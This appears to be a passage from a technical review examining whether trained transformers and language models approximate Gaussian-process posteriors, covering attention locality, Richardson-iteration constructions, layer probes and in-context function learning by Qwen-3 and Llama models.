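The paper describes the change in log loss in five dimensions, from −2.04 to −4.05, as an improvement of about 98.5%. Percentages mean little here, because log loss for a continuous output has no natural zero. Multiplying all outputs by ten would add 2.3 to both losses, making them 0.26 and −1.75, but the difference would still be 2.01 nats. This difference means that the decoupled network gave the true outputs about 7.5 times as much probability density, as a geometric mean.

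Sharma and colleagues also argue that their attention has the locality that Nagler's theorem requires, but there is an error in their proof that the total weight on distant examples goes to zero as the prompt grows. They bound this weight by the ratio of distant to nearby examples times e^(−δ), where δ is a fixed difference in attention scores. The bound doesn't go to zero, because the ratio approaches a positive constant as the prompt grows. With a fixed encoder and bounded inputs, distant examples keep a fixed share of the weight. The trained network was still more local than the standard one. In its first layer, the weights fell roughly exponentially with distance, while standard attention spread them almost evenly.

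Easier training probably explains the improvement in ten dimensions better than locality does. The network with standard attention barely learned the task, and its error stayed high however many examples it received. Giving it only the nearest neighbours didn't help. In one dimension, where it had learned the task, using only the nearest neighbours did help and could slightly outperform decoupled attention.

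The transformers were also very small. The ten-dimensional one had two layers and a width of 32, and trained on 1.6 million datasets. Müller and colleagues came close to the exact posterior in five dimensions with standard attention and a width of 512, so a larger network might learn the ten-dimensional task with standard attention too. In these experiments, though, the choice of attention mattered more than whether the rest of the network was a transformer or a convolutional network.

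Decoupled attention still can't reproduce a Gaussian process's weights directly. Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a single layer can't produce the weights of 0.83 and −0.37 from the earlier example. Other parts of the network have to compensate. When Sharma and colleagues removed the learned output layer, the loss rose from about −3.1 to −0.9.

They also used the method to predict voltages in a simulated power grid from 64 electrical loads. The transformer was over 60 times faster than the Gaussian process, but its squared error was about seven times as large when loads varied by 5% and 200 times as large when they varied by 50%. At one point in the grid, 67% of the voltages fell within one standard deviation of the transformer's prediction, close to the 68% expected of a well-calibrated Gaussian. The Gaussian process's intervals were far too wide and contained 99.9%. This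 coverage makes the transformer useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the transformer matches a Gaussian-process posterior, because the voltages were not drawn from the training prior.

### Newer measurements of uncertainty

Kang and colleagues compared a simplified transformer's whole predictive distribution with the exact one, for a squared-exponential kernel with known settings. The transformer can solve for the mean and variance step by step across its layers. They measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance fell as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 32 and the number of bins from 16 to 256.

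Kang and colleagues also checked 90% prediction intervals with 16-dimensional inputs. As with LinearPFN, coverage alone is a weak test, because under this prior a network could reach 90% without using the examples, by giving intervals about 3.6 wide. If the function were known exactly, the intervals would need to be only 1.5 wide, to allow for the noise. They therefore also compared the average width with that of the exact posterior.

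They trained networks on prompts of at most 128, 256 or 512 examples and tested them on up to 1,024. Deeper networks and longer training prompts brought coverage and width closer to the exact values. For a given network, however, the distance from the exact distribution grew as the test prompts got longer, even though longer prompts contain more information about the function. On house prices in Sacramento, a trained network's intervals were close to those of a fitted Gaussian process, except in areas with no examples nearby.

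When the exact posterior has no formula, a long sampling run can approximate it. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, did this for a classification prior based on random neural networks, using 24 Markov chains for each dataset. Unlike in the comparison of Müller and colleagues, the sampler did better than the trained network, but only slightly. The gap appeared mainly at context lengths that were rare in training. It occurred on short prompts when all training lengths were equally likely, and on long prompts when training favoured short ones. A small share of the inputs accounted for most of the gap.

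Hülskamp and colleagues also describe a way to detect part of the gap without a reference posterior. Train several networks independently, and let q̄ be the average of their predictive distributions q₁, …, q_K. For the exact distribution p,

(1/K) Σ KL(p‖q_k) = KL(p‖q̄) + gain,

where the gain is the networks' average expected log loss minus that of q̄. Test data from the prior are enough to estimate the gain. Since KL(p‖q̄) can't be negative, the gain is a lower bound on the networks' average distance from the posterior. It misses any error that all the networks share.

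In their experiments on real datasets, two networks of the same design chose different classes for 9.1% of test cases after training on about 10,000 simulated datasets, and still for 7.6% after training on many more. Some of this disagreement may come from real data that the prior doesn't cover. For Gaussian processes with unknown kernel settings, researchers could avoid that problem by measuring the gain on functions drawn from the prior. That would give a minimum size for the gap that Müller and colleagues could not measure.

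## How the layers approach the Gaussian-process posterior mean

Computing the posterior mean of a Gaussian process normally requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per example. Trained transformers approximate it in a single pass. One explanation is that each layer refines the previous layer's approximate solution, as in the constructions for the Lasso. In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a transformer that works this way and looked for signs of the same method in trained networks.

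### Softmax and the kernel matrix

Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the n examples, y the list of outputs and λ the noise variance. To compute the posterior mean, first solve

(K + λI)w = y

for w, which holds one coefficient per example. The prediction at a new input x is then Σᵢ wᵢ K(xᵢ, x). With any other positive λ, the same steps give kernel ridge regression, which equals the posterior mean only when λ is the noise variance.

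Richardson iteration solves the system by repeated correction. It starts from w = 0 and adds a multiple η of the current misfit at each step:

w ← w + η[y − (K + λI)w].

Multiplying w by K combines information from every pair of examples, which a transformer can do with attention. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions, then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by its row's total. If the score for examples i and j is −|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2ℓ², its exponential is the squared-exponential kernel Kᵢⱼ. The attention weight is then Kᵢⱼ/Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the sum of row i of K, so attention multiplies w by D⁻¹K, the kernel matrix with each row scaled to sum to one.

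Attention scores are inner products rather than distances, but the two are closely related:

−½|xᵢ − xⱼ|² = xᵢ·xⱼ − ½|xᵢ|² − ½|xⱼ|².

The |xᵢ|² term is the same for the whole row, so it cancels in the softmax. The |xⱼ|² term does not cancel, so Yan and colleagues add each input's squared norm to the prompt as an extra feature. If all the inputs lie on a sphere, the norms are equal and the extra feature is unnecessary.

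Because attention supplies D⁻¹K instead of K, the construction divides each equation by its row sum. This leaves the solution unchanged and gives the update

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (η/Dᵢ)[yᵢ − Σⱼ Kᵢⱼwⱼ − λwᵢ].

This is preconditioned Richardson iteration. The preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies both sides of a system to make it easier to solve, is D⁻¹. Attention computes the sum over j, already divided by Dᵢ, and the feedforward layers do the remaining arithmetic separately at each position.

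### Two examples worked through

Suppose the prompt has an output of 1 at x = 0 and an output of 0 at x = 1. The length scale is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The kernel value between the two inputs is 0.61, so both row sums are 1.61. With η = 1, the iteration gives:

| Iteration | Coefficients | Prediction at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.62, 0) | 0.38 |
| 2 | (0.82, −0.24) | 0.46 |
| 3 | (0.97, −0.38) | 0.54 |
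| 10 | (1.28, −0.69) | 0.68 |
| Exact solution | (1.31, −0.72) | 0.69 |

After one iteration, the predicted value at x = 1 is 0.38, although the output there was 0. The second iteration corrects this by making the second coefficient negative. Several attention layers can therefore produce the negative weights that a single layer can't, by subtracting earlier layers' predictions.

After one iteration, the sum of the coefficients is 0.62, close to the correct value of 0.59. The error in their difference shrinks by only 31% per iteration, and would shrink by only 0.4% if the inputs were 0.1 apart and the noise variance were 0.0025. The method quickly finds the broad level of a function but is slow to use small differences between neighbouring outputs.

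### What the theorem guarantees

Yan and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention head can run this method to any accuracy ε, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a squared-exponential kernel and bounded inputs and outputs. The transformer has 2L + 5 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer, where L, the number of iterations, is of order log(1/ε). Three blocks prepare the data, two carry out each iteration, and two produce the prediction.

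The preparation has to recover the row sums Dᵢ, which softmax removes but the update uses. The construction adds a dummy token to the prompt, and in the first block each example's attention score for this token is 0. Since exp(0) = 1, the token's attention weight is 1/(1 + Dᵢ), from which a feedforward layer can compute 1/Dᵢ.

Feedforward layers can't multiply two numbers directly, so the construction uses ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²] and approximates each square with short straight segments. The error falls as the inverse square of the number of segments, so the feedforward width only has to grow as √(n/ε).

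For realistic prompts, the theorem needs millions of iterations to guarantee a small error. With 40 examples on a unit sphere, a length scale of 1, a noise variance of 0.0025 and outputs no larger than 1, it takes about 2.6 million iterations, or more than five million blocks, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. Because the bound's constants depend on λ/n, the required number of iterations grows at least in proportion to the number of examples, n, when the noise variance is fixed. The theorem shows that softmax attention can do the calculation in principle, but it doesn't explain how a 12-layer network gets close to the posterior mean.

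### Predictions from every layer

Yan and colleagues trained networks with the usual 12-layer GPT-2 design on functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and five-dimensional inputs. Each prompt had up to 40 examples, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a separate network for each of three input distributions: uniform on a cube, Gaussian, and uniform on a sphere.

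After 40 examples, the networks' squared errors were higher than those of the exact posterior mean by 15% for spherical inputs, 4% for uniform inputs and 1% for Gaussian inputs. The errors are measured against the noiseless function, so the excess is the Bayes gap as a share of the posterior variance. The network's prediction therefore typically differs from the posterior mean by √0.15, or about 39%, of the posterior standard deviation for spherical inputs, and by about 10% for Gaussian inputs. The networks are close to the posterior mean, though the difference is easy to measure for spherical inputs.

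Yan and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the output from the layer's internal state. The error fell smoothly from layer to layer at every context length, so the model computes the answer gradually. If the early layers only prepared features and a late layer did the whole regression, the error should have stayed high and then dropped suddenly.

A gradual fall doesn't show which method the layers use. To investigate this, Yan and colleagues compared the layers with four iterative methods:

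- Preconditioned Richardson iteration, as above.
- Conjugate gradient, which solves the same equations but uses its earlier steps to choose better directions.
- Gradient descent on a squared-error loss for the coefficients.
- Nesterov's method, which adds momentum to gradient descent.

For each prompt, each layer was compared with every step of each method by the cosine similarity between their vectors of prediction errors across all context lengths. Preconditioned Richardson iteration gave the closest match in 11 of the 12 layers for spherical inputs. Its best-matching step rose steadily with depth, and almost linearly between layers 2 and 10 (R² = 0.976). Conjugate gradient converged within a few steps, much faster than the network, and the two descent methods were too slow to reach the network's accuracy.

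### Why the match does not identify the solver

All four methods start by predicting zero and converge to the same posterior mean, so their errors are identical at the start and almost identical after convergence. A late layer that is close to the posterior mean will therefore resemble the late steps of every method that has had time to converge. Only the intermediate steps can distinguish the methods, and a method's speed during those steps depends on its step size.

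The paper gives the step size for preconditioned Richardson iteration as 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the preconditioned matrix. On the spherical task, the largest eigenvalue is roughly 3,000 times the smallest. With that step size, the average level of the predicted function would alternate between too high and too low, and its error would shrink by less than 0.1% at each step. Yan and colleagues report a smooth curve instead, so they probably used a smaller step.

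The poor result for gradient descent also depends on how one writes the problem. Yan and colleagues applied it to the loss

½|Kw − y|² + ½λwᵀKw,

whose gradient is K[(K + λI)w − y]. The extra factor of K roughly squares the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of convergence. Gradient descent on the function itself, with the kernel's own measure of distance between functions, has no such factor and gives exactly the ordinary Richardson update. "Gradient descent" and "solving a linear system" can therefore describe the same sequence of predictions.

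The spherical results also provide little evidence about the preconditioner. With 40 points on a five-dimensional sphere, the row sums differ by only about 7%, so dividing by them is almost the same as using a smaller step. Preconditioned and ordinary Richardson iteration would therefore make nearly the same predictions. The row sums vary more for uniform and Gaussian inputs, where the best-matching step also rose steadily with depth.

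Each trained layer must achieve as much as several of the construction's Richardson steps, which requires a faster method, even if the predictions pass through similar stages. On a rough calculation for the spherical task, the exact posterior mean has an error of about 0.05 after 40 examples. Twelve blocks can fit only three iterations of the construction, which would leave an error above 0.2, and even one iteration per block would leave about 0.1.

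When Yan and colleagues switched to the arc-cosine kernel, which describes the random two-layer ReLU networks discussed earlier, preconditioned Richardson iteration was the closest match in only 7 of 12 layers, and R² fell to 0.93. When they removed the softmax from the attention, no single method matched the network well for all three input distributions. Both results fit the theory, which depends on softmax reproducing a squared-exponential kernel. But an R² of 0.93 is still high, so a steady rise with depth isn't specific to the kernel for which the construction works.

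A further test changed the noise without retraining the network. The table gives squared errors relative to the best predictor for the actual noise. "Fixed" means exact kernel ridge regression with the noise still set to its training value of 0.05.

| Test noise | Sphere, network | Sphere, fixed | Uniform, network | Uniform, fixed | Gaussian, network | Gaussian, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
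| 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.30 | 5.59 | 2.90 | 3.37 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

The network doesn't adjust to the new noise level. Exact Bayesian inference under the training prior wouldn't either, since that prior gives zero probability to any noise level except the one used in training. At high noise, the network does better than the exact calculation with the wrong λ. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited depth, because an iteration that stops early has not yet fitted the noise. That is plausible, but gradient descent stopped early would show the same effect.

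Prompts with very uneven inputs would be a better test of the solver. Suppose 30 examples lie almost on top of one another and one lies far away. Ordinary Richardson iteration needs a step size below about 2/30 to be stable, so the coefficient of the isolated example moves at most a fifteenth of the way to its final value in the first step. The isolated example's row sum is 1, so with preconditioning its coefficient needs only one step. If trained networks use the preconditioner, their early layers should already predict well near the isolated example.

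### Adding the variance

Yan and colleagues' construction computes only the posterior mean. Kang and colleagues showed that the same kind of iteration can also compute the variance. The variance formula contains (K + λI)⁻¹c(x), where c(x) lists the kernel values between x and the examples, so the network can solve the same equations with c(x) in place of y.

In the two-point example, the exact posterior variance at x = −1 is 0.61. One iteration gives 0.76 and three give 0.69, so a network that stops too early overestimates the variance. With several queries, the variance also takes more computation than the mean. One set of coefficients gives the mean everywhere, but c(x) differs for each query, so each query needs its own solution.

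A small feedforward network can then turn the mean μ and variance τ into probabilities for the output bins. Apart from a constant, the log density of a Gaussian at the centre z of a bin is

(μ/τ)z − z²/(2τ).

The feedforward network only has to compute μ/τ and −1/(2τ), because z and z² are fixed for each bin and the final softmax removes the term that doesn't depend on z. Kang and colleagues prove that the output's total variation distance from the exact distribution is at most of the order of the sum of four terms. The first falls exponentially with depth, the second is the feedforward network's error, the third is inversely proportional to the number of bins, and the fourth is the probability outside the range of the bins.

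The iteration updates the function's values at the examples and the query, instead of one coefficient per example. Without preconditioning, both versions make the same predictions at every step, so even a perfect match between layers and iterations would not show which quantities the network stores.

Kang and colleagues also explain why dividing by the row sums helps with prompts of different lengths. Without this division, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix grows in proportion to n, so the largest safe step size shrinks like 1/n. A network with a fixed step may be too slow on short prompts and unstable on long ones. With the division, the largest eigenvalue stays close to 1 when the noise is small.

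They tested this with 32-layer networks trained on prompts of 64 to 128 examples. The distance from the exact distribution rose sharply outside the training range without normalised attention, but stayed stable from 40 to 200 examples with it. But normalisation doesn't remove the slow components. For this kernel, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to n, and so does the number of layers the theory requires.

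In the experiments, the total variation distance fell roughly as a power of the depth, more slowly than the exponential rate in the theorem. Different parts of the function converge at very different rates, and averaging over them could easily produce this power-law decline. Kang and colleagues also built much of the solution into the networks by keeping many of the simplified transformer's weights at zero, following the pattern of their construction. The results therefore show that training can find good settings for this kind of solver, but not that an ordinary transformer would learn to implement one.

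### Where the kernel comes from

Both constructions assume that the network's weights already contain the right kernel. If the kernel changes from prompt to prompt, the network must also infer it from the examples. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for information about the kernel inside seven trained networks. Four were published networks for tabular data, two were trained on Gaussian processes with varied frequencies, and one was trained only on decision trees.

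Each network received sine waves of different frequencies, and its final internal state was averaged over the query positions. A linear probe recovered the frequency from this average with an R² of at least 0.95 in all seven networks. In one of the two Gaussian-process networks, R² was 0.998, compared with 0.18 for an untrained network of the same design. A nonlinear probe reached at least 0.99 on the untrained network. The frequency was therefore recoverable even with random weights, and training made it recoverable with a linear probe.

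To test whether networks use this information, the researchers replaced part of the internal state with the state from another prompt. In a version of the decision-tree network, they did this for the 16 of 192 directions most closely related to frequency. This moved the predictions 68% of the way towards those for the other prompt, while replacing 16 random directions moved them only 6%. The network uses these directions even though its training prior contained no waves or Gaussian processes. A representation of frequency is therefore weak evidence that a network computes a Gaussian-process posterior.

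A decoder trained on the internal states of one of the Gaussian-process networks turns them into an explicit kernel. It outputs the variance at each frequency, which determines any kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Gaussian-process regression with the decoded kernel was competitive with methods that fit a kernel to each dataset, and about 200 times faster. Using the internal states of an untrained network instead raised the error in the kernel about a hundredfold.

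When the kernel settings are unknown, the exact prediction averages over the possible kernels, while the decoder returns only one kernel. The sine-wave test can't show whether a network represents several possibilities, because its prompts had 250 examples, which leave almost no doubt about the frequency. Short prompts that fit two very different length scales would be more informative. A network that follows the posterior should then predict a value between those for the two kernels, and that value should change with the evidence.

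Training can also teach a network which directions in the input matter. *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning* (Shen, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) studied functions that depend on only a few directions in the input, the same ones in every prompt. The final layer's attention scores correlated strongly with an ideal kernel that measures distance only along those directions. A network could use such a learned distance in the iterations above, in place of the ordinary distance between inputs.

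For these nonlinear functions, however, Shen and colleagues take a kernel smoother as the ideal predictor. It averages the outputs with weights Kᵢ(x)/Σⱼ Kⱼ(x), where Kᵢ(x) is the kernel value between example i and the query. A single softmax attention layer can compute this average directly. Unlike the smoother, the posterior mean accounts for the overlap between examples and returns to the prior mean far from the data. In the two-point example, the smoother predicts 0.82 at x = −1 and the posterior mean predicts 0.69. At x = −3, the smoother predicts 0.97 and the posterior mean 0.01. Both predictors use the same kernel values, so attention scores that resemble the kernel are consistent with either.

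Their other task, which is closer to Bayesian inference, uses linear functions whose weight vectors all lie in one low-dimensional subspace. The ideal predictor is least squares within that subspace, which equals the posterior mean if the outputs have no noise and the weight vectors are standard Gaussian within the subspace. The weight it gives each example output depends on all the inputs in the prompt, through the inverse of a matrix. The final layer's attention scores again resembled these weights. So for this task the scores contain more than the similarity between pairs of inputs, and earlier layers must have supplied the rest.

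## Language models shown functions drawn from a Gaussian process

The transformers in the previous sections were mostly tested on functions from the same priors as their training functions. A pretrained language model learned from text, so it has no known prior whose posterior it should compute. Researchers can still show it functions drawn from a Gaussian process and ask which prior would explain its predictions. But because the prior is unknown, they can't easily tell whether a preference for simple functions comes from the prior, the marginal likelihood or training.

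### Functions written as text

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The prompt describes the model as a "number predictor", lists up to 49 pairs of X and Y values, and ends with a new X. The model must reply with only its best estimate of Y. For functions with two, three or four inputs, they used a similar prompt that describes the model as a "function approximator".

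The functions come from two kernels. The squared exponential kernel gives very smooth functions, while the Matérn ½ kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), gives jagged ones. Each kernel has a length scale ℓ of 1 or 8, and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 29. Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions per kernel and set both the function variance and the noise variance to 0.001.

### Two reference errors

The lower reference is Gaussian-process regression on the same examples. The upper reference is a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest example. Akata and colleagues score absolute error against noisy outputs. For a Gaussian error, the average absolute error is 0.80 times the standard deviation. Noise alone therefore produces an average error of 0.025, even for a predictor that knows the function, and always answering zero gives an average error of 0.036.

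The table gives the errors that these settings imply after 49 examples with one input. The posterior values use the approximation applied earlier to two-layer networks, with noise added.

| Kernel | Exact posterior mean | Always zero | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 8 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Matérn ½, ℓ = 8 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
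| Matérn ½, ℓ = 1 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.039 |

(The paper writes the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ where the usual formula has ℓ². With ℓ², the first value would be 0.026.)

The nearest-neighbour rule can never beat always answering zero on this task. The copied output and the target are both noisy, so the variance of the rule's error is at least 0.002, which equals the full variance of the outputs. The paper's printed formula for this rule lacks a square root that its derivation includes. This is probably a misprint, because without the root the formula gives an error below the level that noise alone imposes.

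### The learning curves

Akata and colleagues plotted the errors and described the gaps in words. On functions of one input, the Qwen-3 models' error approached that of the Gaussian process as the number of examples grew, and stayed well below that of the nearest-neighbour rule. The error curves were steeper for smoother kernels. When ℓ = 8, beating the nearest-neighbour rule is good evidence that the models learned something about the function, because the rule does about as well there as always answering zero. It is weak evidence for the Matérn kernel with ℓ = 1, where a model that had learned only that the outputs are close to zero would have an error about halfway between those of the Gaussian process and the nearest-neighbour rule.

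A language model has to learn the size of the outputs from the prompt, which may explain much of the early improvement. In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners*, Voudouris, Akata and Schulz (2025) showed results only from the tenth prediction onward because the first errors were very large. They gave Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters up to 199 examples. Errors were lower for smoother functions and larger models, and every model's errors approached a theoretical lower bound by the end.

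At short length scales, the Qwen-3 models sometimes had a lower error than the Gaussian process after a few examples. No method can beat the exact posterior mean on average here, because a Gaussian's mean is also its median and therefore minimises expected absolute error. So either the Gaussian process used for comparison did not give the exact posterior, or the difference was due to chance. With 200 functions, the average error at one context length has a standard error of up to 0.002, which is large compared with the gaps in the table.

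The 14-billion-parameter model did noticeably better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model did not improve significantly on the 14-billion one. Akata and colleagues suggest a logarithmic scaling law, but such a law would predict a larger gain from 14 to 32 billion parameters (a factor of 2.3) than from 8 to 14 billion (a factor of 1.75).

They also found similar errors with one to four inputs and considered this impressive, but 49 examples are very sparse in four dimensions. With the squared-exponential kernel as printed and ℓ = 8, even the exact posterior mean would do less than 1% better than always answering zero. With ℓ² in the formula, it would do about 13% better. A model that ignored the inputs could therefore come close to the lower reference.

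Other model families did worse. Google's Gemma models were fairly good, but among the Llama models only the 70-billion-parameter version occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule. The other Llama models would have done better by always predicting zero. Both Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger one was worse.

### Inferring a kernel from the predictions

Akata and colleagues inferred the model's implied prior by computing a Gaussian-process posterior for each prompt under several candidate kernels, then finding the log density each posterior assigned to the model's answer. The kernel with the highest average log density best describes the model. With one input, the rough Matérn ½ kernel scored highest and the squared exponential lowest, even on functions drawn from the squared exponential. Shorter length scales also scored higher.

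This method can confuse roughness with error. If the model's answer is a distance r from the posterior mean and the posterior variance is v, the log density is

−½ log(2πv) − r²/2v.

Suppose two kernels give the same posterior mean but variances of 0.01 and 0.1. An answer 0.05 from the mean has a log density of 1.26 under the narrower posterior and 0.22 under the wider one. At 0.5 from the mean, the log densities are −11.1 and −1.0, so the wider posterior now fits better. Rough kernels usually have wider posteriors, so a model that makes large errors will appear biased toward rough functions.

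Akata and colleagues found that the method also favoured the Matérn ½ kernel when they applied it to predictions from a squared-exponential Gaussian process. They then added an extra variance, estimated from all the predictions together, to every posterior. After this correction, the language models' answers were more likely under smoother kernels in some cases, though shorter length scales still scored higher. The study therefore doesn't establish that the models are biased towards rougher functions than the data warrant.

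Large errors appear to strongly affect the reported values. On squared-exponential functions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average log density under that kernel with ℓ = 8 was −6,390. If the posterior variance includes the stated noise, the root-mean-square distance of the model's answers from the posterior mean must be at least 3.6, which is 80 times the standard deviation of the outputs. Either some answers were extremely inaccurate or the analysis used different settings from those in the paper.

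With more inputs, the apparent preference reversed. An intermediate Matérn kernel scored highest with two inputs, and the squared exponential with three or four. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models favour smoother functions in higher dimensions. But their analysis gives the candidate kernels a variance of 1, a thousand times the variance of the functions, so the outputs are all close to zero on that scale. With four inputs, the examples are also so far apart that every posterior stays almost as wide as the prior. The 8-billion-parameter model's average log density was −0.75 under the squared exponential and −0.88 under Matérn ½, while an answer at the centre of the prior would score −0.92. The squared exponential probably scores highest because its posterior is slightly narrower, and a model that always answered zero would show the same preference.

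### Fine-tuning on smooth functions

Akata and colleagues next trained the models on functions of one input, drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and ℓ = 8. The models' earlier answers had been least likely under this kernel. The researchers froze the original weights and trained small matrices added to every layer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct output token by token. In reinforcement learning, it generated several answers to each prompt and received higher rewards for those with smaller absolute error.

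Both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's error on new functions closer to that of the Gaussian process. The table gives the average log density under the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 8, before training and after 2,000 steps.

| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, squared exponential | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 14 billion, squared exponential | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
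| 8 billion, Matérn ½ | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion, Matérn ½ | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

The 8-billion model improved substantially on functions from the training kernel. The 14-billion model hardly changed, and after supervised training its answers were slightly less likely under that kernel. (The paper lists this fall of 190 as a rise.)

The implied prior changed less than the improvement suggests. After supervised training, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers still scored far higher under ℓ = 1 (−28) than under ℓ = 8. Its score rose at every length scale, as it would if the model simply made fewer large errors. Akata and colleagues give this explanation for similar results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

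On Matérn functions, the score rose after reinforcement learning and fell after supervised training. Akata and colleagues suggest that supervised training may overfit to the squared-exponential kernel, while reinforcement learning generalises better. However, a model that had fully adopted the squared-exponential prior would follow that prior's posterior mean on any function, so its score under that kernel should have risen on Matérn functions too. The scores also don't measure accuracy, because the best predictions for a Matérn function differ from those the squared-exponential kernel gives.

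The two training losses may explain part of the difference. The supervised loss is a log loss, which trains the model to match the posterior predictive distribution, and a random draw from that distribution has √2 times the typical error of its mean. Rewarding small absolute errors trains the model to give the median. The comparison could therefore depend on how the researchers turned the model's probabilities into a single answer.

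### Copying and averaging nearby values

Akata and colleagues argue that the models are not simply recalling earlier values, because they beat the nearest-neighbour rule. This rules out copying one value, but the models could still be averaging several, which removes most of the noise that makes copying so inaccurate. For the squared exponential with ℓ = 8, averaging the five nearest outputs would give an error of about 0.028 after 49 examples, compared with 0.027 for the exact posterior mean.

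Other work makes it plausible that language models rely partly on nearby values. *Context parroting* (2025) describes a time-series model that often forecasts by finding the closest match to recent values and copying what came next. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, found that language models predicted better when the prompt listed the examples in order of distance from the query. They suggest that this order helps the model give more weight to nearby points. Under any fixed Gaussian-process prior, the exact posterior doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so a model whose predictions change with the order can't be computing that posterior exactly.

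Local averaging can't explain everything language models do with numbers. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3 Opus on linear functions with three inputs, only one of which mattered. Given 50 examples, Claude had an average error of 0.14, close to linear regression's 0.12. A random forest, which averages the outputs of similar examples, had an error of 5.32. However, *On Evaluating LLMs' Capabilities as Functional Approximators* (Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4, given 25 raw number pairs, did worse than a small neural network on eight of ten one-input functions.

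### Number formats and prompt wording

How a model reads and writes numbers also affects its predictions. Requeima and colleagues found larger errors when outputs had a wider range or included negative values. They also repeated one of Vacareanu and colleagues' experiments with the same small Llama model and data. Ordering the examples by distance and taking the median of several sampled answers cut the average error from 3.14 to 0.84. Since the error depends this much on the method, the model's prior alone can't explain it.

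The outputs in the Gaussian-process study may be difficult for language models because they are so small. About 97% lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the first decimal is nearly always zero and the outputs differ mainly in the later decimals. *MoMaTune* (2026) reports that changing a number's first decimal moved Qwen3-14B's internal representation only about twice as far as changing its fourth, although the first change is 1,000 times larger. *Benford's Curse* (2025) studies another possible source of bias: numbers in ordinary text often begin with small digits. A model could learn a bias towards these digits without being biased towards any kind of function.

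Models also split numbers into tokens differently. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) explains that Llama 3 can output several digits at once, while Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral output one at a time. In small networks trained on three-digit addition, the best runs averaged 100% accuracy when each digit was a token and 85% when each whole number was. This might help explain why the Llama models did worse than Qwen-3, but not why the Mistral models did worst of all.

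The implied prior depends on the words around the numbers, even when the numbers stay the same. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on physical formulas with two inputs. The two inputs were always equal in the examples, so the models could tell their roles apart only by their names. The models mostly followed the names, and swapping the names usually reversed the predicted relation. As Ma and colleagues added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the examples. In four of the five models, this shift was consistent with Bayesian updating.

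On 20 real datasets, adding the variable names raised the median R² by 0.34 with five examples and by 0.04 with 100. Akata and colleagues' prompts have no meaningful variable names, but they change the model's role from "number predictor" to "function approximator" when there is more than one input. Their comparison across dimensions therefore changes the wording as well as the functions.
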